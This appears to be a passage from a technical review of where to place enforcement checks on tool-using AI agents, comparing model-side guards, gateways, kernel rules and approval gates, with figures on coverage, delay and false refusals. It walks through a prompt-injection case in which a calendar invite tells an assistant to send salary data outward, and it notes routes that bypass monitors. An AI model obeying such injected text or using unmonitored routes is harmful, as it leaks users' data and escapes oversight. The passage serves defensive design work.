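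An operator can draw up such a list for one deployment. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) recommends auditing every path through which an agent can affect anything outside its boundary, and points out that a "deny by default" rule doesn't apply to an operation that never reaches the enforcement point. *ZeroGate* (2026) adds two tests to run before relying on a gate. The operator should try to reach the protected destination directly with the agent's real credentials, and should switch the gate off to confirm that nothing else can carry out the operation. The operator shouldn't claim that the gate covers any route that fails these tests.

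### Context near the model, authority near the resource

*guardscope* separates what a monitor can inspect from which paths it covers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, connects the two and distinguishes six placements for an enforcement point, listed here from the model outwards.

| Placement | What it usually observes | Main weakness |
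|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls can take another route |
| In the orchestrator, the software that runs the main agent | Task, steps and sub-agents | Works within one framework |
| Around a tool | The tool's arguments | Can't observe hidden side effects |
| At a gateway or tool server | Operation, resource and access token | May not know the task or what influenced it |
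| At the sandbox or operating system | Files, processes and network | Can't judge the purpose of an application's request |
| In the service behind the tool | The final operation on a resource | Often knows only who holds the credential |

Monitor placement is a trade-off between context and authority. A monitor closer to the resource is harder to avoid and has more power to enforce a decision than one closer to the model, but it has less information about the task and why the request arrived.

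This rule of thumb is useful, but "authority" here can't mean the number of paths covered. In *guardscope*'s derivation, the harness checks five paths and a plain gateway only one, although the gateway is closer to the resource. A check closer to a resource has more control over that particular resource. The clearest case is a check inside the bank, which has no corresponding design in *guardscope*. The bank receives every transfer, whichever of the 15 paths led to it, so its check would cover all payments from that account, but it would not cover file deletions.

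The loss of context is also avoidable, because components can be sent more than they normally receive. If the payment agent passes on a grant signed at the client boundary, the bank can check the transfer against the user's task. Surapani and colleagues allow for this when they rate the service's view of earlier steps as weak "unless claims preserved". A monitor next to the model has the context but can miss calls that take another route. Extra information can't solve this, so somebody has to close that route or put a second check on it.

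### One refused call, five placements

The review illustrates the trade-off with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, but one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant reads the calendar, which the task allows, then proposes to look up the salary and send an email. In the review's reference design, the monitor blocks both calls because neither is part of the task and both were prompted by untrusted text.

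Surapani and colleagues then move the enforcement point and follow the attempted email again.

- A guard next to the model can block the call, but it doesn't know that the arguments came from the invitation unless another component supplies that record. If a sub-agent calls the email tool by another route, the guard never receives the call.
- A wrapper around the email tool can require an internal recipient. It can't tell this message from an external one that the user wanted.
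- A gateway receives a valid token and an outside address. Without further claims about the task, it must refuse all external email or let this one through.
- A guard in the orchestrator, with access to the provenance record, can refuse this email and allow a legitimate one.
- A check in the email service still applies if the call went round the orchestrator.

They conclude that no single placement both observes the workflow and controls the boundary. The trace is a worked example, not an experiment, and two of its steps are open to question. First, the service can refuse a call that bypassed the orchestrator only if it has grounds for refusing. If it has only a valid credential and an outside address to go on, it faces the same dilemma as the gateway. Second, the orchestrator's provenance record isn't needed to block the email in this example. The task was to summarise meetings, so a list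 of permitted actions derived from that request, like CaMeL's program, would already exclude sending an email. Provenance becomes necessary when the user has asked for an email and the attacker changes only its recipient or contents.

### When a second layer helps

Both studies recommend using more than one layer of checks. Surapani and colleagues would combine a guard near the model with checks at the tool, gateway, sandbox and service. *guardscope* favours pairing the harness with the kernel, and its results show that other combinations may not check any more actions. When the researchers put a gateway behind the harness's own permission system, the pair checked the same seven tool calls as the permission system alone and missed the same eight other actions. The gateway did let the company compare the harness's record of a call with the request that reached the gateway. The designs above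 the kernel all miss the same five paths, so combining them would not check those paths.

*guardscope* overstates this in its finding that composition adds features to inspect "but not coverage". In its own derivation, harness permissions check five paths but do nothing about direct network traffic, which the stronger gateway designs prevent. Combining the two would therefore check five paths and prevent a sixth. The table also lists two paths as bypassed when a gateway is added to the harness, apparently an oversight, since the gateway alone can check them in some configurations.

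The harness and the kernel complement each other better. ActPlane and the harness each checked seven of the eight actions that the other missed. Both missed the same network action, so a system with both would have left one of the 15 actions unchecked, though nobody ran that combination. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, gives the kernel a similar supporting role. The kernel can enforce fixed prohibitions on files and addresses, but it has no access to the user's request, so the specification calls for another layer to judge whether an action fits the task. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar limit for gateways. A compromised agent runtime that keeps its own built-in tools can use them without consulting the gateway, so the design relies on sandboxing to deal with those tools.

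Two layers may also check the same action, so that one might catch what the other misses. Suppose the layers allow a forbidden action with probabilities m₁ and m₂. If their errors are independent, both allow it with probability m₁m₂, so two layers that each miss 10 per cent of forbidden actions would together miss 1 per cent. If they always make the same errors, together they still miss 10 per cent.

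In run 2, a wrapper around `transfer`, a gateway and the bank all make the same error because none of them has access to the user's request. Adding more checks of this kind doesn't help the company tell the runs apart.

Using layers that see different information doesn't solve this if each layer decides separately. In run 2, an input guardrail correctly allows a request for a summary, the gateway allows a transfer that looks ordinary, and the payment goes through. The company has all the evidence it needs to refuse the payment, but that evidence is split between the guardrail and the gateway, so the request, or a signed grant derived from it, has to reach the gateway.

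Layered defences can also interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) stacked four defences around an agent's memory, and one of them, which reorders search results, lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The researchers noticed the fault because of the crash and fixed it before the reported runs, but a fault that didn't cause a crash could have been mistaken for an ordinary result.

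### Blocking a route instead of inspecting it

Some of the gateway's weaknesses disappear if the agent can reach the network only through it. In *guardscope*'s second gateway design, a network filter denied direct outgoing connections, and the kernel record confirmed that neither of the two network actions took effect. The filter blocked all direct connections without inspecting them, so it couldn't misjudge them, be misled by their contents or fail to decode them, as an inspecting monitor can.

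Blocking compared rather well with the more ambitious designs on this workload. The strongest gateway design checked all seven tool calls and prevented both network actions, leaving six actions outside its control. Harness permissions and ActPlane each left eight actions outside their control. However, the filter doesn't help with operations that stay on the local machine, and in the derivation it doesn't stop traffic through a local intermediary.

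Blocking also makes another monitor's guarantee believable. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested how agent frameworks pause for a person's approval. In all five frameworks that offer approval before an action, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, the pause held back one call while another action from the same step took effect. A person could therefore reject a plan after part of it had happened. When live models drove the unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It should be rarer in ordinary use, because models on a standard customer-service benchmark tended to make changes one at a time. However, injected text could reliably produce the dangerous pattern.

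Khan's remedy is an external gate that every side effect must pass through. The gate holds all side effects during a pause and discards them after a rejection. This works only if the agent can't reach the outside world another way. For network effects, Khan has the kernel enforce the route through the gate rather than relying on developers to wrap every tool, since one forgotten tool would break the guarantee. Other channels, such as shared files, need their own restrictions.

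Blocking a route also stops legitimate uses of it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a system with a guard that checks each proposed call and a sandbox with no route to the network. The sandbox alone would block traffic that the user's task requires, so when the guard approves an outgoing request, the harness makes it on the agent's behalf. The agent's own code still has no network access, but the sandbox no longer restricts approved requests, so nothing will stop one that the guard approves by mistake.

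Blocking therefore suits routes that the task doesn't need. Blocking the transfer tool in run 1 would also block the payment that the user wants. But the payment agent needs no route to the bank except the gateway, so a company can close all the others and concentrate its rules, records and approval requests at the gateway.

### What each layer adds in delay and false refusals

Checking every action takes time, though usually much less than the model does. According to Surapani and colleagues, a fixed rule takes microseconds, while a policy that considers the task, the chain of delegation and the sources of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, a workflow with 100 calls would take ten seconds longer. They suggest a quick check for routine calls and a full evaluation for risky or unfamiliar ones. An attacker could then overload the full evaluation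 by provoking many borderline calls, which it would have to refuse or let through.

False refusals are probably the more serious drawback, and Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always omit them. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks in conversation, includes them. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, it compares a fixed-rule guard with two versions of a guard that queries a language model about each proposed change. The table shows its results alongside those for Khan's gate and ActPlane.

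| Layer | Added delay or work | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on tool calls (*TACT-Bench*) | No model calls | 0% |
| Language model on tool calls (*TACT-Bench*) | 0.69–0.91 model calls per task | 4.3–8.2% |
| External gate for side effects (Khan) | About 1 millisecond per change | None on legitimate changes |
| Kernel rules (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.9–8.4% more time | 18 of 76 compliant runs |

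These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the layers. Somebody also had to derive the fixed rules from the policy by hand, and those rules blocked only three of 232 calls. Khan's gate had an easier job than the others because it enforces pauses and rejections without assessing whether an action is wise.

Seventeen of ActPlane's 18 false refusals came from overly broad rules, not from the kernel. A language model had translated the rules from projects' written instructions. In the same test, checks at the tool boundary produced 24 to 28 false refusals and detected only 34 to 40 per cent of violations, against ActPlane's 77.2 per cent. The difference in detection came mainly from violations inside scripts and other programs, where there is little for a check on tool calls to inspect.

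When ActPlane returned an explanation of which rule an agent had broken and how to comply, the agent corrected itself after 97.7 per cent of detected violations, compared with 31.4 per cent when it returned a generic error. A kernel monitor needs some connection to the harness to deliver such an explanation, though not to refuse the action.

False refusals accumulate when every layer has to approve an action. If one layer wrongly refuses 4 per cent of harmless actions and another refuses 8 per cent, together they will refuse between 8 and 12 per cent, depending on how often they refuse the same ones. If both layers judge the same arguments, they may also miss the same harmful actions, so the second layer may add too little protection to justify the extra refusals. Closing a network route or adding a kernel rule against reading one credential file interferes much less with harmless work, provided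 that no legitimate task needs the route or the file. The company can then use the language model only for calls that exact rules can't settle, which reduces both the delay it adds and the number of harmless actions it can wrongly refuse.
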